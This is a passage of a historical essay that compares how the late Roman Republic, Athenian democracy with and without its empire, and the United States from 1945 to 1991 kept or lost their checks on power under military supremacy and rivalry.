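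Poor citizens therefore had reasons to back anyone who got results. In 67, when pirates were interrupting the grain supply, the assembly gave Pompey command of the whole Mediterranean, although almost every senator opposed it. In 66 it gave him the war against Mithridates. In 59 it gave Caesar a five-year command that led to the conquest of Gaul, and in 55 it extended that command. Brunt, as Santangelo reads him, attributes the Republic's fall to the loss of solidarity between Senate and people and to the people's growing willingness to accept one man's rule. If Millar is right that the crowd held real power, it used some of that power to create the commands that ended the Republic.

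Romans had made exceptions like these before. In 210, with Hannibal still in Italy, the assembly sent the young Scipio, who had never held a senior office, to command in Spain. After the war the state restored its limits. A law of 180 set minimum ages for the main offices, and by about 150 the law barred anyone from holding the consulship twice. This is the best Roman evidence for Hamilton's view, because the Romans loosened the rules when they were in danger and the Senate was able to tighten them again after victory. But the Senate failed to restore the limits after Marius, and by the 50s the exceptions had become the normal way to fight a large war. Lintott, writing in 1994, called the army "the one perennially successful department" of the Roman state, and thought Mediterranean expansion had let it dominate politics.

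### Whether the Republic was still working in 50 BC

Gruen denied that the Republic's fall was inevitable. In *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974), he argued that the institutions Sulla left behind mostly held and that the Republic remained viable well into the 50s BC. He thought the civil war of 49 BC broke the system, and that historians had wrongly interpreted the preceding decades in light of the collapse.

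Events in the last months of peace support him. According to Appian, the Senate voted 370 to 22 in December 50 BC that Caesar and Pompey should both give up their commands, but a small group of Caesar's enemies ignored the vote. Brunt disagreed with much of this approach but also gave weight to chance. According to Duplá-Ansuategui, he thought the consuls of 50 and 49 were unusually belligerent when most senators seemed to want a peaceful solution.

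Other evidence counts against Gruen's view. Rome began both 53 and 52 without consuls because of bribery and rioting. In January of 52 a mob burned down the Senate house, and the Senate then made Pompey sole consul, although the office was meant to be shared by two men. Michael Crawford complained that Gruen had left out the central part of the story, the forces that drove the Senate from power. Gruen later said, in a remark Santangelo cites, that he had been impressed by the stability of American institutions through the turmoil of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Christian Meier took nearly the opposite view to Gruen's in 1966. He called the late Republic a "crisis without alternative", in which competition among nobles and the rise of a few overly powerful men left no room for reform, and nobody had another system to propose.

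Gruen is probably right that Romans could have avoided war in 49 BC, but that does not explain why peace depended on two men agreeing to disarm. A republic in that position can survive several quarrels, but eventually it will have one that nobody settles. The erosion thesis depends on how much Rome's supremacy helped put the Republic in that position.

Supremacy also let Romans fight civil wars for a generation without losing their empire, though it didn't make them want to. Caesar could lead his legions out of newly conquered Gaul because no foreign power was ready to seize it or to invade Italy during a civil war. A Roman general who turned his army on Rome in 215 would have handed the city to Hannibal. After Caesar's murder in 44, Romans fought each other on and off for more than a decade, and the most serious foreign attack was the Parthian occupation of Syria in 40, which lasted about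 two years.

Octavian, Caesar's heir, won the last of these wars at Actium in 31 BC. In 27 BC he formally returned power to the Senate and people, received back the provinces that held most of the army, and took the name Augustus. Consuls still took office every year, but none commanded enough troops to oppose him. The New York Review of Books observes that he avoided the title of king but fooled no one. The assemblies kept electing magistrates, increasingly from candidates he approved, until his successor moved the elections to the Senate in AD 14.

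### What survives of the erosion thesis

Sallust's claim that Romans lived in harmony until 146 is wrong. Gelzer rejected it outright, pointing out that networks of political followers go back as far as the evidence does. The consuls were jailed in 151, while Carthage still stood. But the political killing after 146 was new. Roman tradition held that nobody had died in a political conflict of this kind since the early Republic, so Sallust may have been describing a real change in how Romans fought each other and explaining it badly.

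His explanation also attributes more to fear than fear could have caused. Tiberius Gracchus's killers had grown up when Carthage existed, and losing it as an enemy may have affected how some of them behaved. But Carthage fell 97 years before Caesar invaded Italy in 49, and nobody by then was behaving differently because he had stopped worrying about it. If its fall still mattered, it was through habits and institutions that had changed in the meantime. Fear of enemies had also returned at least twice, with the Cimbri and with Mithridates, without restoring concord for long.

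The parts of the thesis about conquest are better supported. Conquest supplied slaves and money for bribes, and it gave commanders armies that could live off a province. Supremacy also let the state stop taxing its citizens and removed the foreign enemy who would have taken advantage of a civil war. None of these compelled anyone to march on Rome. The Senate could have paid its veterans and enfranchised the Italians before they rebelled, but each time it waited until someone with an army forced it to act.

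Gibler's prediction that safety should make politics more open and commanders less powerful was half right. Roman voters became more assertive after 146, and for a while so did their tribunes, but commanders also grew stronger because Rome kept fighting large wars after the danger of conquest had passed. Rome never brought its armies home after winning supremacy, so its record can't separate the effects of being unrivalled from those of continuing to expand. A republic that did bring them home might have fared quite differently.

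## Athens with and without its empire

Historians can compare Athenian democracy with and without an empire, because Athens lost its empire in 404 BC and then, after about a year of oligarchy, governed itself as a democracy until 322. The Roman Republic allows no such comparison, because Rome still held its conquests when the Republic ended.

### An empire with strong rivals

Athens was never decisively dominant. Pritchard, in *Athenian Democracy at War*, calls it the superpower of the eastern Mediterranean by the 450s, which is a fair description of its power at sea. It had about twenty times as many citizens as an average Greek state, and in the late 430s it could crew 150 triremes, warships with some 200 men each, without hiring foreigners. By 466 at the latest, Athens and its allies had destroyed a Persian fleet of 200 ships at the river Eurymedon. But Sparta still had the better army,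 and Persia was rich enough to pay for another state's navy, as it eventually did for Sparta.

So Athens can't show what happens to a republic that has nobody left to fear. It can show whether the profits of empire and long campaigns overseas undo self-government while strong rivals remain. (The Athenian year began in summer, which is why some of the dates below are double.)

| Date (BC) | Event | Athens abroad | Change at home |
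|---|---|---|---|
| 508/7 | Cleisthenes' reforms | No empire | The assembly and a council of 500 take the final decisions |
| 478 | Athens leads the alliance against Persia | Empire begins | An older, aristocratic council gains influence |
| 462/1 | Ephialtes' reforms | Empire growing | The older council loses most of its powers |
| 451/0 | Pericles' citizenship law | Empire growing | Citizens must have two citizen parents |
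| 411 | The Four Hundred take power | Disaster in Sicily | Oligarchy for about four months |
| 410 | Full democracy returns | Naval victory at Cyzicus | Poorer citizens regain their rights |
| 404 | The Thirty take power | Surrender to Sparta | Oligarchy for about a year |
| 403 | Democracy returns | No empire | A general amnesty |
| 338 | Macedon wins at Chaeronea | Macedon leads Greece | Democracy survives |
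| 322 | Macedon defeats Athens again | Navy lost | Poorer citizens lose their political rights |

### How ordinary citizens gained power

Athens was a democracy before it had an empire. Cleisthenes' reforms registered every citizen in his village or suburb, and Pritchard points out that this gave the state its first effective way to call up a mass army. At first, democracy probably contributed more to the empire than it gained from it.

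The Persian invasion of 480 temporarily strengthened the elite. The *Constitution of Athens*, traditionally attributed to Aristotle but probably written by one of his pupils, says that the Areopagus, a council of former high officials, found the money to pay the crews who fought at Salamis. Its prestige then let it run the state for about seventeen years. In 462/1 the popular leader Ephialtes prosecuted many of its members and transferred its guardianship of the constitution to the council of 500, the assembly and the courts. An assassin killed him soon afterwards, but the reforms lasted. Hamilton would have expected this sequence, since danger gave a small group more power and the citizens took it back within about five years of the victory at Eurymedon.

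Pericles then introduced pay for jurors. In Aristotle's account, he did it to compete with Cimon, a rival rich enough to let anyone from his district eat at his house every day. Pericles couldn't match this from his own fortune, so he gave the people public money. The historian Paul Millett considers this a revolution because state support freed poor citizens from rich patrons. *Freedom and Patronage in the Athenian Democracy* finds this view of patronage too narrowly economic, but the money surely mattered to a juror who might have to judge the man who fed him. In the 450s Athens also opened the archonship, its most prestigious civil office, to men of middling property.

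Aristotle thought sea power gave the masses the confidence to run the state themselves. An anonymous critic of the democracy, known as the Old Oligarch, also wrote that the men who drive the ships hold the power. Vincent Gabrielsen argues instead that the trireme "never was a school of democracy". He says that wealthy citizens were the dominant group in naval finance, and that the fleet turned them from untaxed warriors into taxpayers and military functionaries. But the fleet could have changed the role of the rich and still made the rowers harder to ignore. The better evidence on the rowers comes from 411, when they had to choose between an oligarchy and the democracy.

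### Whether the empire paid for democracy

In 1978 the historian Moses Finley argued that the empire made full Athenian democracy possible. As far as he knew, no other Greek state regularly paid its citizens for holding office or spread the offices so widely. He thought such a radical step needed unusual funds and a strong political motive, and that the empire supplied both.

The benefits of empire reached many people. Aristotle says that tribute, taxes and allied contributions maintained more than 20,000 people, including 6,000 jurors, about 1,400 officials at home and abroad, and thousands of soldiers and sailors in wartime. Finley estimated that as many as 10,000 citizens received confiscated land or the rent from it. Rich men gained too. The state seized one Athenian's estates on the island of Euboea and sold them for 81 talents, if the inscription is right. That is four times the value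 of the largest landholding on record in Athens' own territory.

At Athens, rich and poor shared the profits of conquest, whereas Sallust complained that at Rome a few nobles took them. Sharing the profits probably spared the Athenians a quarrel over who should pay for the democracy.

On rough figures, Athens could have paid its jurors and officials without tribute from its empire. Pritchard puts the cost of political pay in the 420s at 150 talents a year, or about 900,000 days' wages for a labourer. Total revenue was 1,000 talents according to an ancient figure, and the empire brought in 600 of them, which leaves about 400 from domestic sources. But that would not have paid for a large navy as well. If festivals took another 100 talents, the remaining 150 would have paid the crews of only thirty triremes for a five-month season, with nothing left for soldiers or repairs. Some of the domestic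 revenue also came from trade that Athenian power had attracted. These sums suggest that Athens needed the empire less for its juries than for its fleet, where serving in the crews gave poor citizens their political influence.

The main difficulty with Finley's argument, as A. H. M. Jones had already noticed, is that the pay continued after the empire fell. Finley replied that institutions often outlive the conditions that produced them, and gave trial by jury as an example. This is a good defence of his claim about how full democracy began, but in making it he concedes that democracy could last without an empire once citizens were used to it. For a republic that gains or loses supremacy, the relevant question is whether its democracy survives.

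### Democracy on domestic taxes

Historians disagree about how fully Athens restored political pay after 403. Mogens Hansen infers from how rarely the sources mention wages that most officials went unpaid in the fourth century, and he argues that the restored democracy was more conservative than the old one. In *The Public Payment of Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens*, Pritchard (2014) replies that poor men served in offices that took up their whole working day, and could hardly have done so without pay. Hansen thinks they lived on gifts and on public money they held back, but Athenian juries fined officials ten times what they had taken. I think Pritchard has the stronger argument, though silence in the sources is hard to interpret.

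Nobody in this dispute doubts that Athens resumed paying jurors and council members. After losing the empire, Athens also began paying for attendance at the assembly, which Aristotle put first in his list of paid services in the 320s.

Harding, a historian of the city's later administration, writes that tribute covered most state pay in the fifth century, while taxes on the wealthy covered almost all of it in the fourth. By Finley's reasoning this should have been dangerous, because the rich had lost their estates abroad and were paying for other people's political rights, but they tolerated it for about eighty years. Athens was not entirely without an empire in these decades. It led a new league from 378/7, but this league was weaker, and its founding decree forbade Athenians to acquire land in allied territory.

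The Athenians also kept control over their commanders. After the tribute ended, generals regularly had to raise money in the field, a practice that helped free Roman commanders from the Senate. But as Pritchard shows, the Athenians treated this money as public property, and a general had to account for it when he came home. On average, two of each year's ten generals faced a denunciation before the people, and almost all of those were convicted. In 356/5 the people fined Timotheus 100 talents, although he had won many victories for them. He could not pay and died in exile. A general who raises his own funds therefore does not necessarily become his soldiers' master, at least when he commands fellow citizens for short periods and has no province to live off.

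### The Four Hundred

The democracy fell for the first time after a military disaster. Athens sent a large expedition to Sicily in 415 and lost it in 413. Sparta then kept a permanent garrison at Decelea, in Athenian territory, and gained the advantage at sea with Persian support. The war was also costing rich Athenians more, and their political clubs began to organise against the democracy.

According to Aristotle, most citizens accepted oligarchy in 411 because they believed the king of Persia would sooner ally with an oligarchy than with a democracy. The assembly appointed a committee to propose measures for public safety. Its members first abolished the prosecution of people who made illegal proposals, and threatened with death anyone who tried to bring such a case. They could then legally propose almost anything. They ended pay for nearly all offices for the rest of the war, and entrusted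 the government to at least 5,000 citizens with the means to serve the state. A council of 400 would rule until somebody drew up a list of these citizens.

Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, says the assembly ratified the new constitution "without a single opposing voice". By then the plotters had murdered several opponents, and others were afraid to speak. Even so, this was largely the bargain Hamilton described, in which frightened people agree to be less free in return for protection. The Persian alliance that was supposed to protect the Athenians never came.

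The Four Hundred had no control over the fleet, which was stationed at the island of Samos. They sent ten men there to explain that 5,000 citizens were really in charge. Thucydides records that the sailors and soldiers instead swore to keep a democratic government, to carry on the war and to be enemies of the Four Hundred. Many wanted to sail home and attack the Four Hundred, until Alcibiades, an exiled general who had joined the fleet, talked them out of it. The men at Samos held their own assemblies and considered themselves the true Athenian state, contrary to Montesquieu's view that soldiers who served abroad stopped thinking of themselves as citizens.

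At home, the Four Hundred asked Sparta for peace, but Sparta demanded that Athens give up command of the sea. The regime then lost a naval battle and, as a result, nearly all of Euboea, which by this time supplied Athens with more than its own countryside did. After about four months, the Athenians deposed the Four Hundred and handed power to the Five Thousand, the men who could afford their own military equipment. Full democracy soon returned, after the fleet's victory at Cyzicus in 410. The Four Hundred had promised to manage the war better but lost their authority by managing it badly, and they needed the labour of the sailors whose rights they had taken away.

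### The Thirty

In 404 the foreign pressure was direct. Sparta had destroyed the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami the year before and then blockaded the city. Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens* estimates that the peace congress alone took at least two months to arrange and hold, while the Athenians starved. According to Aristotle, the peace terms required them to live under their "ancient constitution", which democrats, oligarchs and moderates each interpreted differently. The Spartan commander, Lysander, backed the oligarchs, and the intimidated assembly voted to put thirty men in charge.

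The Thirty began cautiously. They repealed Ephialtes' laws, took away the courts' supreme power and executed some professional accusers, which many people welcomed. Once they felt secure, they killed at least 1,500 people, choosing those whose influence they feared or whose property they wanted. They promised a share in government to 3,000 citizens but kept rewriting the list. Theramenes, one of the Thirty, objected that they were ruling by force while weaker than the people they ruled. The others put him to death, disarmed everyone outside the 3,000, and brought in a Spartan garrison of about 700.

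This was an attempt to replace citizens' support with a foreign army, whose 700 men were not enough. Xenophon says in *Hellenica* that the exiled general Thrasybulus set out from Thebes with about seventy companions and seized the border fortress of Phyle, where his force soon grew to about 700. The exiles moved on to the port and defeated the Thirty's forces. The next day, the men still holding the city deposed the Thirty and chose ten others to end the war, but the ten asked Sparta for help instead. As the populace went over to the exiles, the men in the city replaced the ten with leaders willing to make peace. Pausanias, one of Sparta's two kings, then helped negotiate a settlement, though he probably could have crushed the exiles.

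The settlement of 403 gave an amnesty to everyone except the Thirty and a few groups of officials, who could also be included if they submitted their conduct to a court. When one returning exile broke the amnesty, the council executed him without trial, and Aristotle says nobody broke it again. The Athenians also used public funds to repay the money the Thirty had borrowed from Sparta. They had no empire and had recently been starving, so neither supremacy nor imperial income can explain why democracy came back. The exiles' courage, Pausanias's decision, and the memory of what the Thirty had done explain more of it.

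Athenian democracy was overthrown in 411 and 404, both times after military defeats. Nobody overthrew it between 478 and 413, while the empire was mostly secure. This pattern does not fit Polybius's comparison of the Athenians to sailors who obey their captain in a storm and quarrel when the sea is calm. The third and more lasting loss of democracy came after Macedon beat Athens in 322. Over the next several decades, according to Harding, the city restricted the franchise, ended pay for some offices and lost its navy. But defeat did not always end the democracy, which had survived a loss to Macedon at Chaeronea in 338. A lot depended on whether the winner wanted a different government in Athens and had Athenians ready to run it.

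### The harm an empire could do without a coup

A count of overthrows may leave out slower damage to democracy. Pericles' law of 451/0 denied citizenship to future children of Athenian men and foreign women. Aristotle says the reason was the growing number of citizens. Many historians suspect that citizens also wanted to share the empire's land and pay among fewer people, which is plausible but hard to prove. The assembly passed the law openly, and the voters were the citizens it favoured, so no check failed. Athens did not become more generous with citizenship after losing its empire. It re-enacted the rule in 403, and the politician Archinus blocked a proposal to give citizenship to everyone who had helped restore the democracy, including some slaves.

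Thucydides blamed the city's decline on its leaders. He thought that Athens under Pericles was a democracy in name but was governed by its first citizen. Pericles' successors were more evenly matched, so each tried to become the leading man by giving the people what they wanted. Aristotle agreed that things got much worse after Pericles died in 429, and complained that Cleon shouted and used coarse abuse from the speakers' platform. Some of this criticism is snobbery about leaders from outside the old families. Aristotle also records in the same passage that the people later condemned two popular leaders to death, so they still had the power to remove them. If Thucydides was right about Pericles, competition between his successors may have made Athens more democratic but worse governed.

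The vote for the Sicilian expedition in 415 BC is the hardest case to dismiss, because the empire shaped what people wanted. Thucydides says most Athenians did not know how large Sicily was, and that ordinary men hoped for immediate wages and for conquests that would provide permanent pay. Nicias, one of the generals, reopened the question at a second meeting and hoped to discourage people by describing the enormous forces the expedition would need, but they voted to give him those forces. The few who still disagreed kept quiet to avoid looking unpatriotic.

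The Sicilian expedition was mainly a failure of judgement. The assembly met twice, heard the case against it and broke no law. Accountability may have made the disaster worse, since Nicias delayed the retreat from Syracuse partly because he feared what the Athenians would do to him at home.

Ostracism had failed as a check shortly before the Sicilian expedition, though. It let citizens vote to exile a politician for ten years, and Aristotle says they used it against anyone who seemed too powerful. In about 416 the supporters of Nicias and Alcibiades, the two obvious candidates for exile, combined to ostracise Hyperbolus instead. Athens never used ostracism again, and the two rivals were soon arguing over Sicily and sharing command of the expedition. If either had been exiled, the expedition might have been smaller or better led, or might never have sailed.

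Checks on the assembly failed more clearly in 406, when it tried the generals who had won the sea battle of Arginusae. An angry majority condemned them together in a single vote, overriding the protections each defendant should have had. According to Aristotle, some of them had taken no part in the battle. But Athens was by then fighting for survival, so the trial is poor evidence that supremacy makes a people reckless.

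### Athens beside Rome and the United States

In his *Classical World* article *American Empire?* (2005), the ancient historian Eric Robinson brought Athens and Rome into the argument about American power. Whether the United States counts as an empire matters here because the Athenian and Roman empires affected politics at home largely through what they took from other people. Roman commanders used provincial wealth to support armies and buy votes, and Athenian citizens drew wages and rents from their empire. The United States has allies and bases across the world, but American taxpayers have paid most of the cost of its forces, and its voters don't live on tribute. If its lead over other states has helped American democracy, it can't have done so in the way Finley described, by sparing the rich from paying for everyone else's political rights.

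## The United States from 1945 to 1991

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It was still the strongest state in the world after the Soviet Union tested its own, but the Soviets could do it more harm each year. We can learn from the monopoly what one republic did with a weapon nobody else had, and from the Cold War how four decades of rivalry affected its checks on power. The two periods overlap because the Cold War had begun by 1947, so some of the offices and powers that people associate with the Soviet threat date from years when only the United States had the bomb.

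### Bringing the army home

The American lead was largest in economic output. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, put American output in 1949 at $255 billion and the resources available to the Soviet Union at about $65 billion. The United States spent about $15 billion (6 percent) on its armed forces, and the Soviet Union about $9 billion (14 percent). *NSC 68* warned that each dollar bought considerably more fighting power in the Soviet Union, because living standards there were so low.

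The United States had 12.2 million people in uniform when the war ended, 7.6 million of them abroad. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the new defence budget set a target of 1.7 million for 1947, a cut of about 85 percent. Many soldiers thought this was too slow. The National WWII Museum's *The Points Were All That Mattered* recounts that thousands protested in London, Paris, Germany and the Philippines in December 1945, although the army had brought more than four million men home by the end of that year. Their families wrote to Congress, and some soldiers threatened to vote Republican.

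In October 1945, the secretaries of war and the navy warned President Truman that disbanding the armed forces so quickly would endanger the country's position in the world. Truman agreed but felt powerless to stop it, according to the University of Central Florida's *Post-War Prosperity and Cold War Fears, 1945-1960*. The United States brought its armies home within about two years, which Rome never did after winning supremacy. No law required this, since Congress could have paid for a larger force. The army consisted largely of conscripts who wanted to leave and could vote, which fits the view that rulers must listen to the people they depend on. But the effect was temporary. Congress let conscription lapse in 1947 and restored it in 1948, and the defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953, during the Korean War.

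### Who held the bomb

The army also tried to keep control of atomic energy by backing a bill that would have given soldiers a large role. The scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it. According to the Arms Control Association, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, helped their case by refusing to give Congress classified information about the bomb. Congress passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon instead of the army's.

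The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the nuclear programme under a five-member commission, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all the material that could be used to make a bomb, and the Act was meant partly to keep Congress informed. A committee of officers could object to the commission's decisions through the secretaries of war and the navy, but the president made the final decision. He could also order the commission to give weapons to the armed forces. The Act therefore kept generals from controlling the bomb by default, but did much less to limit the president.

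In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the armed services asked Truman for custody of the whole atomic stockpile. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes the White House meeting on 21 July at which James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, presented the request. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal delays in a surprise attack, and that soldiers needed practice with a weapon before they used it. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the issue was civilian control, and that Truman would have to settle it. Truman told the officers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

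Truman's reasons were partly constitutional. In a statement published that week and kept by the Truman Library (1948), he said that a free society places civil authority above military power. He was also keeping the decision to use the bomb for himself. The National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), a declassified record, reports him saying that the use of the bomb was his responsibility and that he proposed to keep it. In September he tacitly approved a secret paper, NSC-30, under which the president alone would decide whether to use atomic weapons. Wellerstein calls it the first official document to establish that authority. The 1946 Act contained no rule about use, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out, so civilian control came to mean control by the president alone.

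Civilian custody did not last long. Truman sent non-nuclear bomb components to British bases in 1950 and handed some weapons over to the military in 1951, and from Eisenhower's presidency onward the military held nearly all of them. Nuclear Secrecy, a history blog, attributes the change to many small decisions, each of which gave the military a little more control. Officers were still required to have authority from the president before using a weapon.

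### Why nobody used the monopoly to rule

The United States had only 2 atomic bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to figures the Department of Energy released after the Cold War. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. It thought the attack might kill as many as 2.7 million people and would make most of the survivors more willing to fight. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the planners who drew up the next war plan assumed Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe despite the bombing, and the Allies would have to fight their way back as they had in 1944.

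The bomb was not much more useful as a threat. Holloway finds that Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union, though he sent bombers to Europe as a signal during the Berlin crisis. Those bombers could not carry atomic weapons. Stalin expected the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to extract concessions, and he became more stubborn to avoid looking weak. The monopoly made him cautious about starting a war but gave Washington little control over what he did in the territory he already held.

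Some people wanted a preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, lists those Quester discusses, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill, General Groves and the mathematician John von Neumann. In Quester's view, the war never happened because a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood.

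*NSC 68*, written by Truman's advisers, partly supports Quester. It says that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive", but it first argues that the attack would not work. As long as the bomb could not win a war, the United States gave up little by showing moral restraint, so the years of monopoly cannot show how strong that restraint was. The next few years are a better test. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had plutonium for only about three bombs, including the one it had tested, and in 1950 the United States had 299. Truman still did not attack, but he also had practical reasons not to, since Western Europe was as exposed to the Soviet army as before. He was not opposed to using the bomb in all circumstances, since he had ordered its use against Japan.

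The United States occupied and governed Japan and part of Germany after the Second World War. It returned power to elected governments in West Germany in 1949 and in Japan in 1952, though American troops stayed in both. It did so partly because occupation was expensive and partly because it wanted allies against the Soviet Union. Without a Soviet rival, it might have governed both longer, or it might have left sooner and withdrawn its troops.

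Inside the United States, the bomb was almost useless for seizing power. Governing a city after a coup takes soldiers who will occupy buildings and arrest people, and those soldiers were going home. Civilians also had custody of the bombs, few officers knew how to assemble them, and Americans had been in the habit of following the Constitution for more than 150 years. No American leader is known to have attempted a coup, so nobody knows whether the law alone would have stopped one. A technology that could replace soldiers and police would have been a much harder test of American democracy than a bomb that could only destroy cities.

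### What presidents gained

The National Security Act of 1947 put the armed services under a secretary of defense. It also created two permanent bodies: the National Security Council, which advises the president, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Members of Congress feared a secret police, so they denied the CIA police powers and any internal security role. Before the war, the United States had never had comparable institutions in peacetime.

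Secrecy made the nuclear arsenal harder to supervise. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew, and thought the question went "to the very heart of our democratic system". Voters could not judge whether the country needed a larger army without knowing whether it had many atomic bombs, its main weapon. Truman called secrecy distasteful to a free people and expected it to end once the world agreed on international control of atomic energy, but no such agreement was reached. According to the New York Review of Books, the debate over building a hydrogen bomb was for a long time secret and limited to a few people.

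The government also began to investigate its own employees, as *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak, 1988) describes. In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty investigations of everyone taking a job in the executive branch. That December the attorney general published a list of organisations he considered subversive, which private employers also used. At first the government could dismiss an official only if it had reasonable grounds to believe him disloyal. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard to a reasonable doubt about the official's loyalty, and investigators reopened the cases of 565 people they had already cleared.

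Congressional committees also hunted for communists in unions, schools and minority organisations, and Senator Joseph McCarthy became the best known of the hunters. The opposition party attacked President Truman for doing too little, and he tightened his own programme as the attacks continued. The public's fear reduced civil liberties without producing the unity that Gibler's theory predicts, in which the opposition rallies behind the leader when people feel threatened.

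Covert action, secret operations to influence other countries, was the least visible gain. *NSC 68* recommended "fomenting and supporting unrest and revolt" in countries under Soviet control. The CIA later helped overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. *NSC 68* also called for a full public explanation of American policy, but it stayed secret until 1975.

### How long the checks took to recover

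| Power | When presidents began to use it | First serious check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing industry in wartime without Congress | April 1952 | Steel seizure ruling, June 1952 | 8 weeks |
| Loyalty investigations and lists | 1947 | Supreme Court rulings, from 1951 | 4 years |
| Large wars without a vote of Congress | 1950 | War Powers Resolution, 1973 | 23 years |
| Covert action | 1947–48 | Church Committee, 1975 | About 27 years |
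| Sole control of nuclear use | 1948 | None by 1991 | More than 40 years |

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, the government's lawyers argued that because the president had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, he also had the power to secure steel for them. Justice Jackson wrote in his concurring opinion that no doctrine seemed "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president, whose conduct abroad was largely uncontrolled and often unknown, expand his power at home by starting a foreign venture. Chalmers Johnson later feared much the same thing.

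Jackson held that a president has the most power when he acts with the approval of Congress. Where Congress has neither approved nor forbidden something, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and whether he has the power tends to depend on events. He has the least power when he acts against what Congress wants. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had passed three laws on taking property and Truman had used none of them. Jackson also thought the framers suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that governments under Germany's Weimar constitution had suspended individual rights on more than 250 occasions in thirteen years, until Hitler had them suspended permanently.

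The Supreme Court's 1952 ruling in Youngstown limited presidents' power at home much more than their power abroad. Justice Jackson was willing to give the president the widest latitude in commanding forces against the outside world, but he also warned that a passive Congress invites presidents to act alone. Congress never voted on whether to go to war in Korea. In 1964, after a few days' debate, it gave President Johnson broad authority to use force in Vietnam, which it later regretted.

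In 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. It requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves. Presidents have disputed whether it binds them, and its time limit does not prevent wars that end within 60 days.

Frank Church's Senate committee, which began work in 1975, had a stronger effect because it exposed things that almost nobody in Congress had known. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and had opened Americans' mail for twenty years. It also found that the FBI had spied on lawful political groups, wiretapped Martin Luther King and tried to drive him out of public life. Congress then set up permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies, and in 1978 it required the government to get warrants from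 a special court for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the country.

How long checks took to return depended mostly on secrecy. The steel companies knew at once what Truman had done and could afford lawyers, whereas people whose letters the CIA was opening did not know they had grounds to sue. The American record therefore suggests that checks on some government powers return far faster than checks on others. The recovery of the 1970s also happened while the Soviet Union was still a formidable rival. Improved relations with Moscow may have helped, but Vietnam and the Watergate scandal contributed more to the recovery than any new feeling of safety.

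### Why no garrison state formed

Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) examines why the United States did not become the garrison state Lasswell had described. Friedberg studied how the country obtained money, soldiers, weapons, military research and supporting industries between 1945 and about 1961. In all five areas, influential people proposed policies that would have required more from citizens and given the central government more power, but the country adopted milder ones. According to the Claremont Review of Books, the alternatives might have included central planning of industry, much higher taxes and government arms factories.

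Friedberg's explanation has two main parts. The Constitution divides power between Congress and the president, so many people could block attempts to build a stronger state. Americans also distrusted central government, and some of the government's highest officials were among the most determined opponents of expanding it. Friedberg admits that many of the Southern Democrats who wanted a weak government in Washington wanted it because they were racists.

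The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested a rival explanation, that nuclear weapons let a weak government build the world's most formidable armed forces without mobilising society. Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons did not make this choice inevitable, since the Soviet Union also had them and kept an intrusive state and an enormous army. His comparison shows that nuclear weapons were not enough by themselves to produce restraint, but they may still have made it easier. The United States would have found it harder to resist the planners if it had needed to match the Soviet army man for man.

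Fear of a garrison state also influenced American leaders during the Cold War. *NSC 68* warned that if the United States withdrew from the world and the Soviet Union dominated Europe and Asia, many Americans would want a "regimented system" for defense. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (2021) traces this argument back to Woodrow Wilson and interprets Eisenhower's warning about the "military-industrial complex" in the same way. Eisenhower thought the country needed its new arms industry but wanted citizens to watch it closely.

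The historian Michael Hogan is less impressed with the result. In *A Cross of Iron*, quoted in the Claremont Review, he accepts that things could have been much worse, but he says Americans still had to live with military influence in civilian affairs, higher taxes, less money for housing and schools, and "an increasingly imperial presidency". The phrase recalls *The Imperial Presidency* (1973), by Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in Kennedy's White House. Schlesinger argued that repeated foreign crises had helped presidents take the decision to go to war away from Congress. In his view, Nixon then tried to govern at home with the secrecy and freedom from oversight that earlier presidents had claimed in foreign affairs.

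Friedberg and Hogan disagree mainly because Friedberg compares the Cold War state with the one that planners wanted, while Hogan compares it with the country before the war. Friedberg also says that he is not mainly concerned with the Cold War's effects on domestic politics or law. We can judge how much the government took from society by its low taxes and private arms factories, but a president can run secret operations on a small budget. Schlesinger's question about who controls the president matters more for the survival of self-government, and on that question the record is worse than Friedberg's book suggests. Even so, Nixon resigned in 1974 once it was clear that Congress would remove him, and the army played no part in it.

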